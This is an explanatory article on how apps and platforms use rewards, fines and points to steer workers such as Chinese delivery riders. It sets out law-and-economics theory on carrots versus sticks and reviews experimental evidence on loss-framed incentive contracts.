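# Rewards and penalties in algorithms that steer behaviour

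## What counts as a reward or a penalty when software delivers it?

An incentive scheme is a rule that attaches a consequence to a measured behaviour, as piece rates, parking fines and school prizes do. Economists and lawyers usually call a promised gain for complying a carrot and a threatened loss for not complying a stick. Since the 2000s, companies and governments have moved many such schemes into software. Food-delivery apps time each trip and adjust the rider's pay, and ride-hailing apps drop drivers with poor ratings. Some health insurers give points to customers whose phones record enough exercise. Chinese authorities keep lists of tax evaders and others, who may then be unable to buy tickets for high-speed trains. Chatbots can praise or flatter their users.

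Comparing promised gains with threatened losses requires telling them apart, which is harder than it looks when an app delivers the consequence.

### The measurement loop

*On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) uses the term "algorithmic regulation" for digital systems that monitor people and give them automatic, personal incentives. The idea comes from the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who proposed in 2013 that governments copy the way ride-hailing apps regulate drivers, by stating a clear outcome, measuring in real time whether it happens, and adjusting the rules based on the measurements.

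Software that steers behaviour through rewards and penalties repeats four steps. It measures something, either directly (the minutes a delivery takes) or through other people's judgement (a customer's rating). It turns the measurements into a score and stores it under the person's identity. It compares the score with a rule, such as a minimum or a ranking. Then it delivers a consequence, the person adjusts, and measurement starts again.

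All four steps appear in a lawsuit that the 臺灣士林地方法院 (2025), a district court in Taiwan, dismissed. According to the driver who sued, customers of the Q-Taxi fleet rated him and the company totalled the ratings every week. In October 2023 the company found his total too low and stopped sending him passengers for three days. A week later it found his total too low again, stopped his work for five days and required several hours of training. He argued that the ratings reflected customers' tastes and were a poor measure of his driving.

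Whether a rider is penalised for lateness depends partly on how the software measures it. On Chinese delivery apps the clock starts when the customer places the order, according to Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026). One rider complained to Seow and Zhang (2021), reporters for the news agency AFP, that the allotted time included the cooking, so a slow kitchen could cost him money. In August 2026 the platforms Meituan, Taobao Flash Shopping and JD said that in Beijing they would add the time riders spend at red lights back to the delivery window. A rider in Tianjin told Xinhua that windows of 30 minutes had grown to about 50 in heavy rain. These longer windows leave the consequence of lateness in place, but fewer riders are late.

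Money is the most obvious consequence that software can deliver. It can also open or close access to work, as in the Taiwanese case, or to a service. iChongqing, a news site, reports that when drivers repeatedly block a passenger, the ride-hailing company Didi warns that passenger of a possible longer wait for a car. Platforms can also rank workers, as Meituan did in 2022 when it introduced "service star" levels for some of its riders. A marketplace can make a seller more or less visible by moving the seller's goods up or down its search results. Software can also deliver praise or, through a published blacklist, public shame, both at little expense.

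A reward or a penalty leaves an option open and changes its value, whereas some rules based on measurements remove the option. *美团推进算法治理优化* (云飞, 2026) reports that Meituan's app reminds riders to rest after eight hours of accumulated order time and logs them off after twelve. The log-off is a limit rather than a penalty because riders cannot work a thirteenth hour and accept a fine for it.

### The baseline

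A consequence is a gain or a loss only relative to a baseline, the situation it is compared with. A reward leaves people who comply better off than the baseline, and a penalty leaves people who don't comply worse off.

*Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017), a survey of the law and economics of incentives, uses the situation before the rule as the baseline. In its example, a task takes $90 worth of effort. If a ruler promises $100 for doing it, the person ends up $10 better off than before, and anyone who declines stays where they were. If the ruler instead threatens to take $100 from people who refuse, the person does the task and ends up $90 worse off. Unlike a reward, a penalty takes away the option of staying in the old situation, even from people who comply and never pay a fine.

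Now take a courier and three ways of paying for a day's work.

| Scheme | Punctual day | Late day |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 100 + 10 = 110 yuan | 100 yuan |
| Fine | 110 yuan | 110 − 10 = 100 yuan |
| Points | 110 yuan | 110 yuan, less 10 points that may later cost orders |

The size of the deduction is realistic. iChongqing cites an industry white paper that puts late-delivery fines at 7 to 15 percent of riders' monthly income, and 10 yuan out of 110 is about 9 percent.

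The bonus scheme and the fine scheme pay the same sum in every case, so their wording cannot settle whether they reward or penalise the courier. One way to decide is to compare them with the courier's earlier pay. If the platform used to pay a flat 100 yuan for the same work, both schemes are rewards, since a late courier still gets 100. If it used to pay a flat 110, both are penalties, including the one the contract calls a bonus. The baseline could instead be what the courier expected or what the courier is owed, and philosophers who write about coercion disagree over which to use.

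### Why the label might matter

If the sums are equal, a courier who cared only about money would behave the same way under either wording. The best-known reason to doubt that real couriers do is loss aversion. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, and that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size.

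Kahneman and Tversky described the felt value of gains and losses with a curve called the value function. The curve is zero at the reference point and flattens out in both directions, so the step from 10 to 20 yuan matters more than the step from 110 to 120. It is steeper for losses than for gains. In a 1992 paper they estimated that a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88.

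For the courier, gaining 10 yuan is worth about 7.6 on this scale and losing 10 yuan about −17.1. Suppose the effort of hurrying to be punctual has a value of −12. Hurrying is then not worthwhile under the bonus wording, where the reference point is 100 yuan, but it is under the fine wording, where the reference point is 110. The platform changes the courier's behaviour by changing the wording, without spending more.

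The calculation assumes that the wording moves the courier's reference point, but it may not. A courier who has earned 100 yuan a day for years may go on thinking of 100 as normal, however a new contract is worded. Or the bonus may arrive so regularly that 110 becomes normal and a missed bonus feels like a fine. An early experiment with the same structure suggests that wording can matter. IZA World of Labor, which summarises research on employment, reports that 68 business students chose how hard to work for an imaginary firm, some for $20 plus a $10 bonus and others for $30 minus a $10 penalty. The penalty group chose more effort and rated its contract less fair.

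### Points in place of money

The points scheme in the table is close to what Chinese delivery platforms now do. The All-China Federation of Trade Unions announced in November 2026 that Meituan and Taobao Flash Shopping had stopped fining riders for lateness. In *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, the business reporter 赵 (2026) describes Meituan's replacement for fines, the "Anzhun card", which is modelled on driving-licence points. Riders lose points for being late, and if repeated lateness lowers their score too far, they have to take training or stop receiving orders for a time.

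Whether this is milder than a fine depends on how often the courier is late. Suppose that three late days in a month lead to one day without orders. A courier who is late on one day loses nothing, while the fine scheme would take 10 yuan. A courier who is late on three days loses a day's pay of 110 yuan, nearly four times the 30 yuan they would have lost in fines. The courier also can't tell how much money any single deduction will lose them.

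The press has mostly described the change as a move from punishment to encouragement. Wang (2025), in *Food delivery platforms to abolish late-delivery fines*, calls it a shift to "positive incentive-based management", and Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* (2025) presents a trial at JD as a step away from punishment. Riders are divided. One told China Daily that losing points was better, because riders would not have to rush as much. Another worried that a lower score would cut her wages, since the system does not prioritise low scorers when it assigns orders. By the definitions above, she is describing a penalty that comes later, as lost work.

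A score can also bring a reward. Taobao Flash Shopping pays extra to riders whose service score passes a threshold, according to 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), a regional news report. The same report says that late orders in some pilot cities rose by only about 0.8 percent after fines for lateness ended, though it does not say who collected the figures. Riders may take points nearly as seriously as money, or the fines may never have made deliveries much faster.

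Priority for orders is the hardest consequence to classify. When orders are scarce, moving one courier up the queue moves another down, so a platform can describe the same rule as a reward for high scorers or a penalty for low ones. Keeta, Meituan's delivery app in Hong Kong, ran a scheme named "K Go" that paid a reduced rate of about 25 Hong Kong dollars per order and gave lower priority to riders who declined to join. *Hong Kong workers strike against the algorithmic exploitation of Keeta* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that one worker's daily tasks fell from 50 or 60 to between 13 and 15. A platform could market the scheme as priority for members, but neither choice restored the worker's earlier position, since declining meant far fewer orders and joining meant less money per order.

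### What software adds to older incentives

Employers kept time sheets and paid bonuses long before there were apps, but they can now check on workers more often. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest compare an ordinary bonus, paid only to people whom the employer has checked and found compliant, with a bonus that everyone receives unless a check finds a violation. They call the second kind an "annullable carrot"; others call it a clawback. Suppose the employer checks one day in ten and the bonus is 10 yuan. Under the ordinary bonus, a punctual courier earns an average of 1 yuan a day and a late one earns nothing. Under the clawback, the punctual courier keeps 10 yuan and the late one keeps an average of 9, because most late days go unnoticed. The incentive to be punctual is 1 yuan either way, but the clawback costs the employer far more. If the employer checks every day, the two schemes pay the same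 sums. An app that times every delivery comes close to that, so the main remaining differences are when the bonus is paid and what it is called.

Software also lets an operator set rewards and penalties for each person individually. Cristianini and Scantamburlo compare this with personalised advertising, since both need a way to identify individuals, data about them and usually a score. Two couriers on the same street can get different offers, and then neither can use the other's pay as a baseline.

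Software has also made small rewards and penalties cheap to deliver. 云飞 reports that in 2025 Meituan spent 70 million yuan on almost 1.28 million awards to riders who obeyed traffic rules, or about 55 yuan each. A foreman handing out awards on paper would have struggled with that volume. The platform can also issue or deduct points at no cost.

Some rules are hidden from the people they apply to. 刘, 张 and 周 (2026), in *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析*, studied ride-hailing and taxi drivers in four Chinese cities. They found that ride-hailing drivers commonly work to keep up their account's "weight" in the system, a practice called *yanghao* (roughly "nursing the account"), and that their income matches their effort less and less. They call for platforms to disclose how their algorithms work. In a step in that direction, the courier company SF promised 30 days' notice of major changes that affect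 income under the agreements of November 2026, according to 赵. Without such information, workers may not know which behaviour the rules reward or penalise, or whether a quiet day is a penalty.

### Gaming and manipulation

When people ask whether a scheme resists manipulation, they may have either of two worries in mind. One is that the people it steers may game it, meeting its formal requirements without doing what it was meant to encourage. The other is that its designer may manipulate those people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement.

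A courier can stop the delivery clock early by tapping "delivered" before reaching the door, and platforms punish this as gaming. According to the complaint in 华声在线's *投诉美团平台不合理扣款*, Meituan deducted 50 yuan from a rider in Hunan in October 2026, saying he had marked an order as delivered too early. He denied any violation and lost his appeal in the app, and the county market regulator then mediated a settlement. Meituan's stated reason described the early tap as a mistake. Cheating is hard to distinguish from a mistake because the software records the same tap in both cases.

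Designers can misbehave without manipulating anyone. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out that whoever runs a reward scheme has a motive to withhold bonuses people have earned, and whoever collects the fines has a motive to find violations that never happened. Both are broken promises, but the victim's judgement may be sound throughout. Manipulation needs something more, such as a reward timed to catch people when they are tired, or a rule whose real purpose would put them off if they knew it. Rewording a bonus as a fine is a borderline case. A courier can work out that the pay is equal, but the new wording raises effort only to the extent that the courier treats the two differently.

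If a platform hides its scoring rule, couriers find it harder to game the rule, but also harder to notice when the platform is exploiting them. Publishing the rule lets them check how the platform treats them, but it also shows them how to game it, for example by pressing a particular button early.

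## When does theory favour a penalty, and when a reward?

Most of the law and economics literature on rewards and penalties sets loss aversion aside and assumes, for example, that a courier minds losing a yuan exactly as much as missing out on one. Even under this assumption, rewards and penalties are not interchangeable, because they differ in who pays for the effort and who pays for mistakes.

### The price of a punctual order

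Suppose a courier earns 10 yuan per order and could earn the same elsewhere without rushing. Delivering on time takes extra effort that the courier values at c = 4 yuan, and the platform checks a share q = 0.5 of orders. It either pays a reward R when a checked order is on time or charges a fine F when a checked order is late. Hurrying earns the courier qR on average under the reward scheme and saves qF under the fine scheme, so the courier hurries if that amount is at least c. The reward or fine must therefore be at least 8 yuan. This incentive condition is the same for both schemes.

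However, the two schemes cost the platform different amounts. If every courier hurries, the platform pays an 8-yuan reward on half the orders, or 4 yuan per order on average. Under the fine scheme it pays nothing and collects nothing, because nobody is late. The reward covers the courier's 4 yuan of effort, while under fines even a punctual courier ends up 4 yuan short.

A courier in that position will leave for the other job, which also pays 10 yuan and involves no rushing. To keep the courier, the platform has to raise base pay to 14 yuan, so it spends an extra 4 yuan per order under either scheme. This second requirement, that people do at least as well by staying as by leaving, is called the participation condition.

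Workers usually lose something by leaving a platform, and penalties save the platform money only to the extent that they do. A courier who switches may lose a good rating or wait weeks for a new account. If avoiding this is worth 3 yuan per order to the courier, the platform needs to add only 1 yuan to base pay, and the fine scheme saves it 3 yuan compared with rewards. If it is worth 4 yuan or more, the scheme saves the full 4 yuan.

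In *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci argue that penalties work better than rewards in simple settings, but their analysis assumes that people cannot leave, like a citizen who cannot leave the country or a slave who cannot run away. They warn that some results may change for employers and employees. They add that employment comes close to the assumption when workers sign contracts without reading them, or when the employer sets the rules after the worker has invested in the job. App terms that a worker accepts with a tap and that the platform can later revise seem to fit both descriptions.

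This part of the argument also holds when checking is cheap. If the app times every order, the reward and the fine both fall to 4 yuan, but the platform still pays 4 yuan per order with the reward and nothing with the fine.

Automation does weaken another argument for penalties, that they can require less paperwork. An employer has to process a reward each time someone complies and a fine each time someone doesn't. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that if both cost the same to process, rewards are cheaper only when fewer than half of people comply. That mattered when a clerk handled each payment. Software can add 4 yuan to a pay slip at almost no cost, although a disputed fine may still take up someone's time.

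### Orders that nobody checks

If the platform does not check an order, the courier gets no reward under the reward scheme, like a late courier, and pays no fine under the fine scheme, like a punctual one.

The risk therefore falls on punctual couriers under rewards and on late couriers under fines. A punctual courier working for rewards ends up 4 yuan ahead on half the orders and 4 yuan behind on the other half. Under fines, the punctual courier always spends 4 yuan of effort.

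De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci illustrate this with a building contract that pays either $100 less a penalty for lateness or $91 plus a bonus for punctuality. If the client finds out only one time in ten whether the builder was late, the penalty and the bonus must each be $90 to be worth $9 on average. A punctual builder then always gets $100 under the penalty contract, but gets either $91 or $181 under the bonus contract, for an average of $100.

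People who dislike risk will therefore respond more strongly to a fine than to a reward of the same size. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest derive this from a standard formula for risk aversion. With the courier's numbers and a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.1, the formula gives a required reward of about 10.8 yuan and a required fine of about 6.8 yuan, instead of 8 yuan for both.

An app that times every delivery removes this difference because it checks every order. Even if the app checks only some orders, most of the luck will even out for a courier who makes forty deliveries a day. The argument still applies where checks are rare and the sums are large, for instance if a platform inspects a few riders' vehicles each month and gives a big bonus or fine based on the result.

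### Orders that the software gets wrong

A platform can also make mistakes when it checks orders. Suppose that it again checks half of them, but marks 10 percent of the punctual ones it checks as late. Hurrying now raises the chance of a reward from zero to 0.45 instead of 0.5, so the reward has to grow to 4 / 0.45, or about 8.89 yuan. Hurrying also cuts the chance of a fine from 0.5 to 0.05, which is the same difference of 0.45, so the fine has to grow to about 8.89 yuan as well.

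The table gives the average result per order when all couriers hurry and base pay stays at 10 yuan. The last row covers the opposite mistake, where the software checks late orders and marks 10 percent of them as punctual.

| Mistake | Size of reward or fine | Under rewards | Under fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | Platform pays 4.00; courier breaks even | Platform pays 0; courier loses 4.00 |
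| Punctual marked late | 8.89 | Platform pays 4.00; courier breaks even | Platform collects 0.44; courier loses 4.44 |
| Late marked punctual | 8.89 | Platform pays 4.44; courier gains 0.44 | Platform pays 0; courier loses 4.00 |

In the middle row, one punctual order in twenty is wrongly recorded as late. Under rewards, this hurts the courier who gets the wrong record, but the larger reward makes up for it on average. If the platform refused to enlarge the reward, hurrying would bring in only 3.60 yuan and couriers would stop doing it, so the platform has a reason to care about its mistakes. Under fines, the punctual courier bears the cost of the mistakes and the platform collects the money, unless couriers can threaten to leave. If they can leave freely, the platform has to raise base pay by 4.44 yuan, and after collecting the wrongful fines it has again spent 4 yuan.

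The bottom row shows that the platform bears the cost under rewards. It has to make hurrying worth 4 yuan more than being late, and being late now brings in 0.44 yuan in undeserved rewards.

More frequent checks do not reduce the average loss from wrongful fines. If the platform checks every order, the fine can fall to 4.44 yuan, but it is wrongly charged on one punctual order in ten instead of one in twenty. The average loss is still 0.44 yuan per order, or nearly 18 yuan over a day of forty deliveries. Only better records reduce this loss, to about 0.04 yuan per order if the error rate is 1 percent. If the penalty is the loss of an account instead of a few yuan, a single error can do far more harm.

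When mistakes are common and people can leave the activity, a harsher penalty can reduce the number of people who comply. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2020), in *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, work through an example in which the authority checks everyone but misjudges a quarter of those who comply and a quarter of those who don't. The cost of complying is spread evenly across people between 0 and 1. Some people gain 1.5 from taking part and others gain 0.5, while anyone who stays out gets nothing. Here is what happens to 100 people, 20 with the large gain and 80 with the small one.

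| Scheme | Comply | Break the rule | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Penalty of 2 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Reward of 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Doubling the penalty makes all 20 people with a lot to gain comply, up from half. But people who comply still face a one-in-four chance of a wrongful penalty, and their average loss from it is now 0.5. That cancels the whole gain of the other 80, so the 20 of those 80 who used to take part and comply drop out. A platform that looked only at its active workers would see compliance rise from 75 to 100 percent and might well conclude that the tougher penalty had worked.

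The reward attracts everyone, including 40 people with little to gain who break the rule and hope the authority will reward them by mistake. So when records are poor, penalties drive out honest people and rewards attract people who break the rule.

This problem matters more when errors are common. In Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov's model, with errors in one case in four, a higher penalty backfires if fewer than a third of the people have the large gain. With errors in one case in ten, the model's condition implies that the share would have to be below a ninth. An accurate delivery clock may therefore avoid the problem, while software that guesses at fraud or rudeness may not.

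### Threats that can be used again

When a courier complies, a platform that promised a reward has to pay it, but one that threatened a penalty can use the same threat again. *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest 2005, a draft of an article published in 2010) builds a theory on this difference. Its simplest example is a criminal who threatens to destroy a $100 painting unless the owner pays $90. The owner pays, the criminal repeats the threat the next day, and the owner pays again, spending $180 to protect something worth $100. A single $100 reward, paid as promised, could not get $180 of effort from anyone.

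The effect also works across people. Suppose a platform has ten couriers and can suspend only one, because with two missing it could not serve its customers. A suspension costs a courier 5 yuan, and hurrying takes effort worth 4 yuan. The platform announces a fixed order in which it will check the couriers and says it will suspend the first late one it finds. The first courier hurries, since 4 is less than 5. The second can work this out and is now effectively first in line, so hurries too, and so on down to the tenth. The couriers together put in 40 yuan worth of effort because of one 5-yuan threat, which the platform never carries out. With rewards, it would have to pay each of them at least 4 yuan, or 40 in all.

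The fixed order matters because, if the platform picked at random among the late couriers, the same threat could lead to full compliance or to none. If all ten were late, each would face a one-in-ten chance of losing 5 yuan, an expected loss of only 0.50 yuan, so nobody would have a reason to hurry alone. But if everyone were already on time, they would stay punctual, because a single late courier would be sure of a suspension.

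The effect also depends on the couriers acting separately. If all ten agreed to be late and to share the cost of the one suspension, each would lose 0.50 yuan instead of 4. To break such an agreement, the platform would need a threat worth 40 yuan, as much as the rewards. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest accordingly describe curfews as a way to preserve the effect, and the right to associate as a way to limit it.

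A prize for the fastest courier also makes many people work for a single payment, but on average it does not multiply the effort that payment buys. According to the draft, contestants sometimes put in effort worth more than the prize, but their expected total effort is worth at most as much as the prize.

Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, tested the idea with the Lima district of Jesús María, which could seize money from the bank accounts of about 400 tax debtors a month. They randomly divided 13,432 people who were behind on their property tax into two groups. For one group, the district followed its usual practice of warning almost everyone at once and later acting against some of them. For the other, the researchers ranked the debtors every week by how much the district could expect to collect for its effort. The top 400 got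 a firm deadline, on average six weeks away, after which the district would seize the money. Whenever someone paid, the next person in the ranking moved up.

Over five months the district collected 9.2 percent more from the second group than from the first, with nearly the same number of seizures (533 and 531). Correcting for a few large payments lowers the estimate to 7.5 percent. The gain is much smaller than the one-bullet logic would suggest, apparently because people respond slowly. In theory a debtor at the top of the list pays at once, and the district can then threaten the next one. In Lima, many took weeks, which delayed the threat to the next debtor. A promise to act within twelve weeks, which the district gave to the next 400 people, had only a small effect.

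Software suits this method because it can rerank thousands of people every week and send each of them a personal deadline. But the multiplication effect matters only when a penalty is expensive to carry out. A platform that deducts fines automatically can fine all its late couriers on the same day, so it does not need to reuse one threat. The effect is more relevant to suspensions, which also deprive the platform of a worker. With suspensions, it favours platforms whose workers cannot coordinate.

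### Not knowing what to ask of whom

So far, every courier has had the same cost of hurrying, and the platform has known that cost. In this simple setting, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci prefer penalties because a high enough fine makes everyone comply, so nobody has to pay it. They see two cases in which rewards are better.

One case where theory favours a reward is a specification problem, in which the rule-maker does not know what to demand from each person. Suppose that 100 of a province's one million residents know something about a criminal organisation, and that coming forward would cost each of them $1 million, including the cost of protection. The government could offer a $1 million reward and pay it 100 times, or it could fine everyone who does not come forward and so punish 999,900 people who have nothing to tell. The same reasoning explains why the law rewards composers with copyright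 instead of fining people who fail to write songs. It favours a penalty for hacking, because a reward for not hacking would go mostly to people who don't know how to hack a computer.

Punctuality is easy to define, and the economist Edward Lazear, whose argument De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci summarise, used it as his example of something to enforce with penalties. Arriving very early has no value, so there is a natural upper limit to reward, whereas a salesperson can always sell more. But a courier waiting at a slow kitchen cannot be on time with any reasonable effort. If this happens on one order in five, and the platform checks half the orders and fines late ones 8 yuan, the courier loses an average of 0.80 yuan per order to fines for unavoidable lateness. Under the reward scheme, the courier would miss some rewards but would not earn less than the baseline on those orders.

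Software can help by adjusting targets for conditions that the courier can't control. For example, a platform can add red-light time to the delivery window, as Chinese companies have promised to do in Beijing. But delivery times don't show how hard it was to save each minute. Easy measurement also does little for tasks where the platform can't specify what good work is, such as calming an angry customer. It may make matters worse if the platform demands whatever the app can count, because that encourages workers to game the measure.

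### Asking much more of some than of others

The other case for rewards arises when the rule-maker knows exactly what it wants but wants far more from some people than from others. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci imagine a beach with a thousand visitors. If clearing up their own litter takes each visitor $2 of effort, and each values a cleaner beach at $3, a fine for littering leaves everybody better off. But if it is more efficient for one visitor to clean the whole beach, at an effort of $1,000, a fine could force that person to do it only by making them much worse off for everyone else's benefit. A wage of $1,000 avoids this.

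Rewards can also correct for differences between people in a way that fines cannot. Suppose the app checks every order, and punctuality costs one courier 2 yuan on flat streets and another 8 yuan on a hilly route. A fine of 8 yuan makes both punctual and leaves them 2 and 8 yuan worse off. Lowering the first courier's fine to 2 yuan doesn't change these losses, because both couriers are still punctual and neither pays a fine. Rewards of 2 and 8 yuan cover each courier's cost exactly, so neither is worse off.

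To set such rewards, a platform has to know each person's costs, which was rarely possible before it could track every trip. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci treat the tailored reward as fairer because it leaves the existing distribution of wealth unchanged. The courier on the flat streets may disagree, since a single reward of 8 yuan for everyone would have left that courier with a gain of 6 yuan on each order. The theory counts this gain as a distortion, but it may be the only part of the job that pays well, and tailoring lets the platform keep it.

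### Rule-makers who do not mean well

So far, the behaviour the rule-maker wanted has been worth more than it cost. But a platform might want couriers to give an elaborate greeting at the door, which costs them 4 yuan per order and brings the platform only 1. Under rewards, the platform would have to pay 4 yuan to gain 1, so it drops the idea. Under fines, if couriers can't leave, the platform gains 1 yuan without paying them, and they lose 4.

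De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci conclude that "only sticks can be abused", because a reward has to compensate people for their effort and so protects them from exploitation. Their extreme example of a rule-maker who does not mean well is the slave owner, who relied mostly on punishment. But even slave owners sometimes preferred rewards. In ancient Rome, slaves who ran a business could receive money or their freedom. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci attribute this to the specification problem, since an owner could not spell out what a good manager should do and risked ruining a valuable slave by punishing one who had done his best.

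A reward protects workers only if declining it leaves them as well off as before. If a platform first lowers base pay from 10 yuan to 6 and then offers a 4-yuan reward for the greeting, it pays no more than before, and couriers who decline are 4 yuan worse off. Keeta's scheme in Hong Kong was similar, because declining meant far fewer orders. Workers are protected if the platform can't change the baseline, or if they have another job to go to.

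Courts are another safeguard. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci see little danger of abuse in ordinary contract penalties, because a judge can usually verify whether a builder was late. They worry more about employers, whose contracts leave them much discretion, and the 2005 draft suggests this as one reason why the law restricts fines at work. An app's precise records protect a courier only if someone outside the company can inspect them, because the platform keeps the records, uses them to decide who was late and collects the fine.

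## Do people do more to avoid a loss than to earn a gain?

To test whether loss aversion makes people work harder, researchers give two groups contracts that pay the same sums for the same results. One group earns a bonus by reaching a target, while the other starts with the bonus and loses it by falling short. The second design is called loss framing or a clawback.

### A factory and a school district

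The best-known test took place in a Chinese electronics factory. In *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory* (2009; journal version 2012), Hossain and List sent some workers a letter promising 80 yuan for every week in which their team reached an hourly production target. Other workers were told that they provisionally had the bonus already and would lose 80 yuan of it for every week in which their team missed the target. Output rose under both wordings, and teams with the loss wording produced about 1 percent more than teams with the gain wording. The difference lasted throughout the experiment, which ran for 8 or 16 weeks, so it was more than a brief reaction to the letter.

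The economists Roland Fryer, Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff ran a larger test with teachers in Chicago Heights, Illinois. Some teachers could earn a bonus of up to $8,000 at the end of the school year, depending on how much their students improved. Others received $4,000 at the start of the year and had to pay some or all of it back if their students did not improve enough.

In the first results, a 2012 working paper, clawbacks raised maths scores by between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, while the ordinary bonus had no clear effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. On a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 moves a student in the middle past about 8 of every 100 classmates.) But when the economists repeated the experiment, the clawback had no effect. The version they published in 2022 pools both rounds and reports gains of 0.124 standard deviations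 for the clawback and 0.051 for the bonus. The difference, about 0.07, is much smaller than the first round suggested.

### Twenty-six experiments combined

*A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* (Ferraro and Tracy, 2022) combined the results of 26 experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical average that gives precise studies more weight. All 26 randomly assigned equivalent gain and loss contracts. In 21 of them, people produced more under the loss contract. The pooled effect was 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move an average worker past about 6 of every 100 colleagues.

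The size of the effect depended heavily on where the experiment took place. In laboratories, where most subjects were students doing short tasks, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations. In field experiments, where people did their normal work or studies, it was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.07. In experiments that mixed the two settings, it was 0.21.

This gap may exist because loss framing really works better in a laboratory, where people do a simple task for an hour in front of an experimenter, or because laboratory researchers published mostly their successes. Ferraro and Tracy find evidence of publication bias, since less precise experiments tended to have larger reported effects. They know of no theory that would explain why small experiments should have larger true effects.

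Chance and selective publication can together produce this pattern. The median laboratory experiment had 114 participants. With two equal groups, the measured difference has to be about 0.37 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations, an experiment of this size can reach significance only if chance makes the effect look almost four times as large as it is. If journals publish these results and researchers leave the others unpublished, the published average will be far too high.

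Ferraro and Tracy describe two laboratory experiments with results unfavourable to loss framing that are rarely mentioned in this literature. One is part of a long government report, and the other has a title and abstract about cheating, which increased under loss framing. Without these two experiments, the average laboratory effect rises from 0.33 to 0.52.

A common correction, called trim and fill, estimates which studies are missing and adds them back. It lowers the laboratory average to 0.02, the same as in the field. The confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.23, so a modest effect remains possible. The method also assumes that the lopsided pattern comes from missing studies.

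It also seems to matter little whether workers receive the money in advance or only the wording changes. The average effect was 0.24 with advance payment and 0.08 with wording alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Who works harder

Ferraro and Tracy ran a larger and more realistic laboratory experiment, with 268 students in Atlanta, to see whether it would still produce a big effect. For four minutes, students repeatedly counted the ones in a grid of ones and zeros. They could also press a button for a 20-second break that paid 30 cents, to reflect the fact that people at work usually have something else they could be doing.

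Each student worked one round under each contract, in random order. Under the gain contract, they earned 25 cents per correct grid, up to 100 grids. Under the loss contract, they received $25 in cash beforehand and gave back 25 cents for every grid short of 100. No student solved more than 50 grids, so everyone had to return at least half of the $25.

Students completed 29.3 grids on average under the gain contract and 30.2 under the loss contract. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations, about a third of the average effect in earlier laboratory studies. When Ferraro and Tracy asked which contract students wanted for a third round, 66 percent chose the gain contract, 22 percent chose the loss contract and the rest didn't mind.

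Almost all of the effect came from the 58 students who chose the loss contract. They completed about 3.5 more grids under it, while everyone else improved by about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. Under the gain contract, the 58 had completed 2.6 fewer grids than the others, and the loss contract only brought them up to the others' level. Ferraro and Tracy suggest that a clawback may help people who know they would otherwise find it hard to keep working.

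Chance may explain part of this pattern. The students chose after seeing how both rounds had gone, so a student who happened to do badly under the gain contract and well under the loss contract had a reason to prefer the loss contract. In the data, loss framing would appear to have helped these students even if it had no effect on them.

An employer that wanted to use the effect would need to offer both contracts and let workers choose, and Ferraro and Tracy doubt that the gain would cover the cost of running two systems. That cost is less of an obstacle for a platform, because software can show each worker a different contract at little expense, but the platform would still have to let workers choose or guess who responds to losses.

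### Car dealers who received their bonuses early

Loss framing mostly made no difference in the field experiments in the meta-analysis, but it seems to have done harm in one of them, a trial at car dealerships that involved much more money than the others. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025) describes the trial. It began when managers at a car manufacturer read about loss framing and wanted to prepay the bonuses of all their US dealers. The researchers persuaded them to run a randomised trial first, partly because prepaying amounts to giving every dealer an interest-free loan.

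The manufacturer sorted its cars into two groups of models and set each dealer a separate monthly sales target for each group. According to the working-paper version by Pierce and colleagues, a dealer that reached 110 percent of a target received $700 or $800 for every car of that group sold in the month, including those below the target. For a dealer with average targets, the sale that reached 110 percent therefore brought in $22,300 in what the researchers call the large-bonus group and $12,000 in the small-bonus group.

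Of 1,227 dealers, 294 agreed to take part. The researchers randomised by region, so that close competitors would have the same scheme. At the start of each month from May 2017, 140 dealers received in advance the bonus for reaching 110 percent, which averaged $37,395, and had to return whatever they did not earn. The other 154 still received their bonuses afterwards. The researchers compared how sales changed in the two groups over four months.

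Dealers with prepaid bonuses sold 2.31 fewer cars a month, or 3.8 percent, than they would have otherwise. An earlier draft by Pierce and colleagues put the fall at 5 percent, a figure that still circulates. By the published estimate, the prepaid dealers lost $45 million in revenue over the four months.

The estimate is imprecise. If prepayment had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about 8 or 9 times in 100, more than the usual standard of 5. The trial therefore does not prove that clawbacks reduce sales. It is better evidence against the gain the manufacturer hoped for, since the data rule out, at the usual standard, an increase of more than about a third of a car per dealer per month. Three quarters of the dealers, many of whom disliked the extra accounting, did not take part and might have responded differently.

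Sales of the small-bonus models fell by about 15 percent, a result that chance would produce only about once in 100 times. Sales of the large-bonus models hardly changed on average, but fewer dealers finished the month just below the 110 percent line. Some who would have narrowly missed it seem to have pushed their sales over it. Others ended up much further below it, apparently because they gave up for the month, in some cases turning to the small-bonus cars instead.

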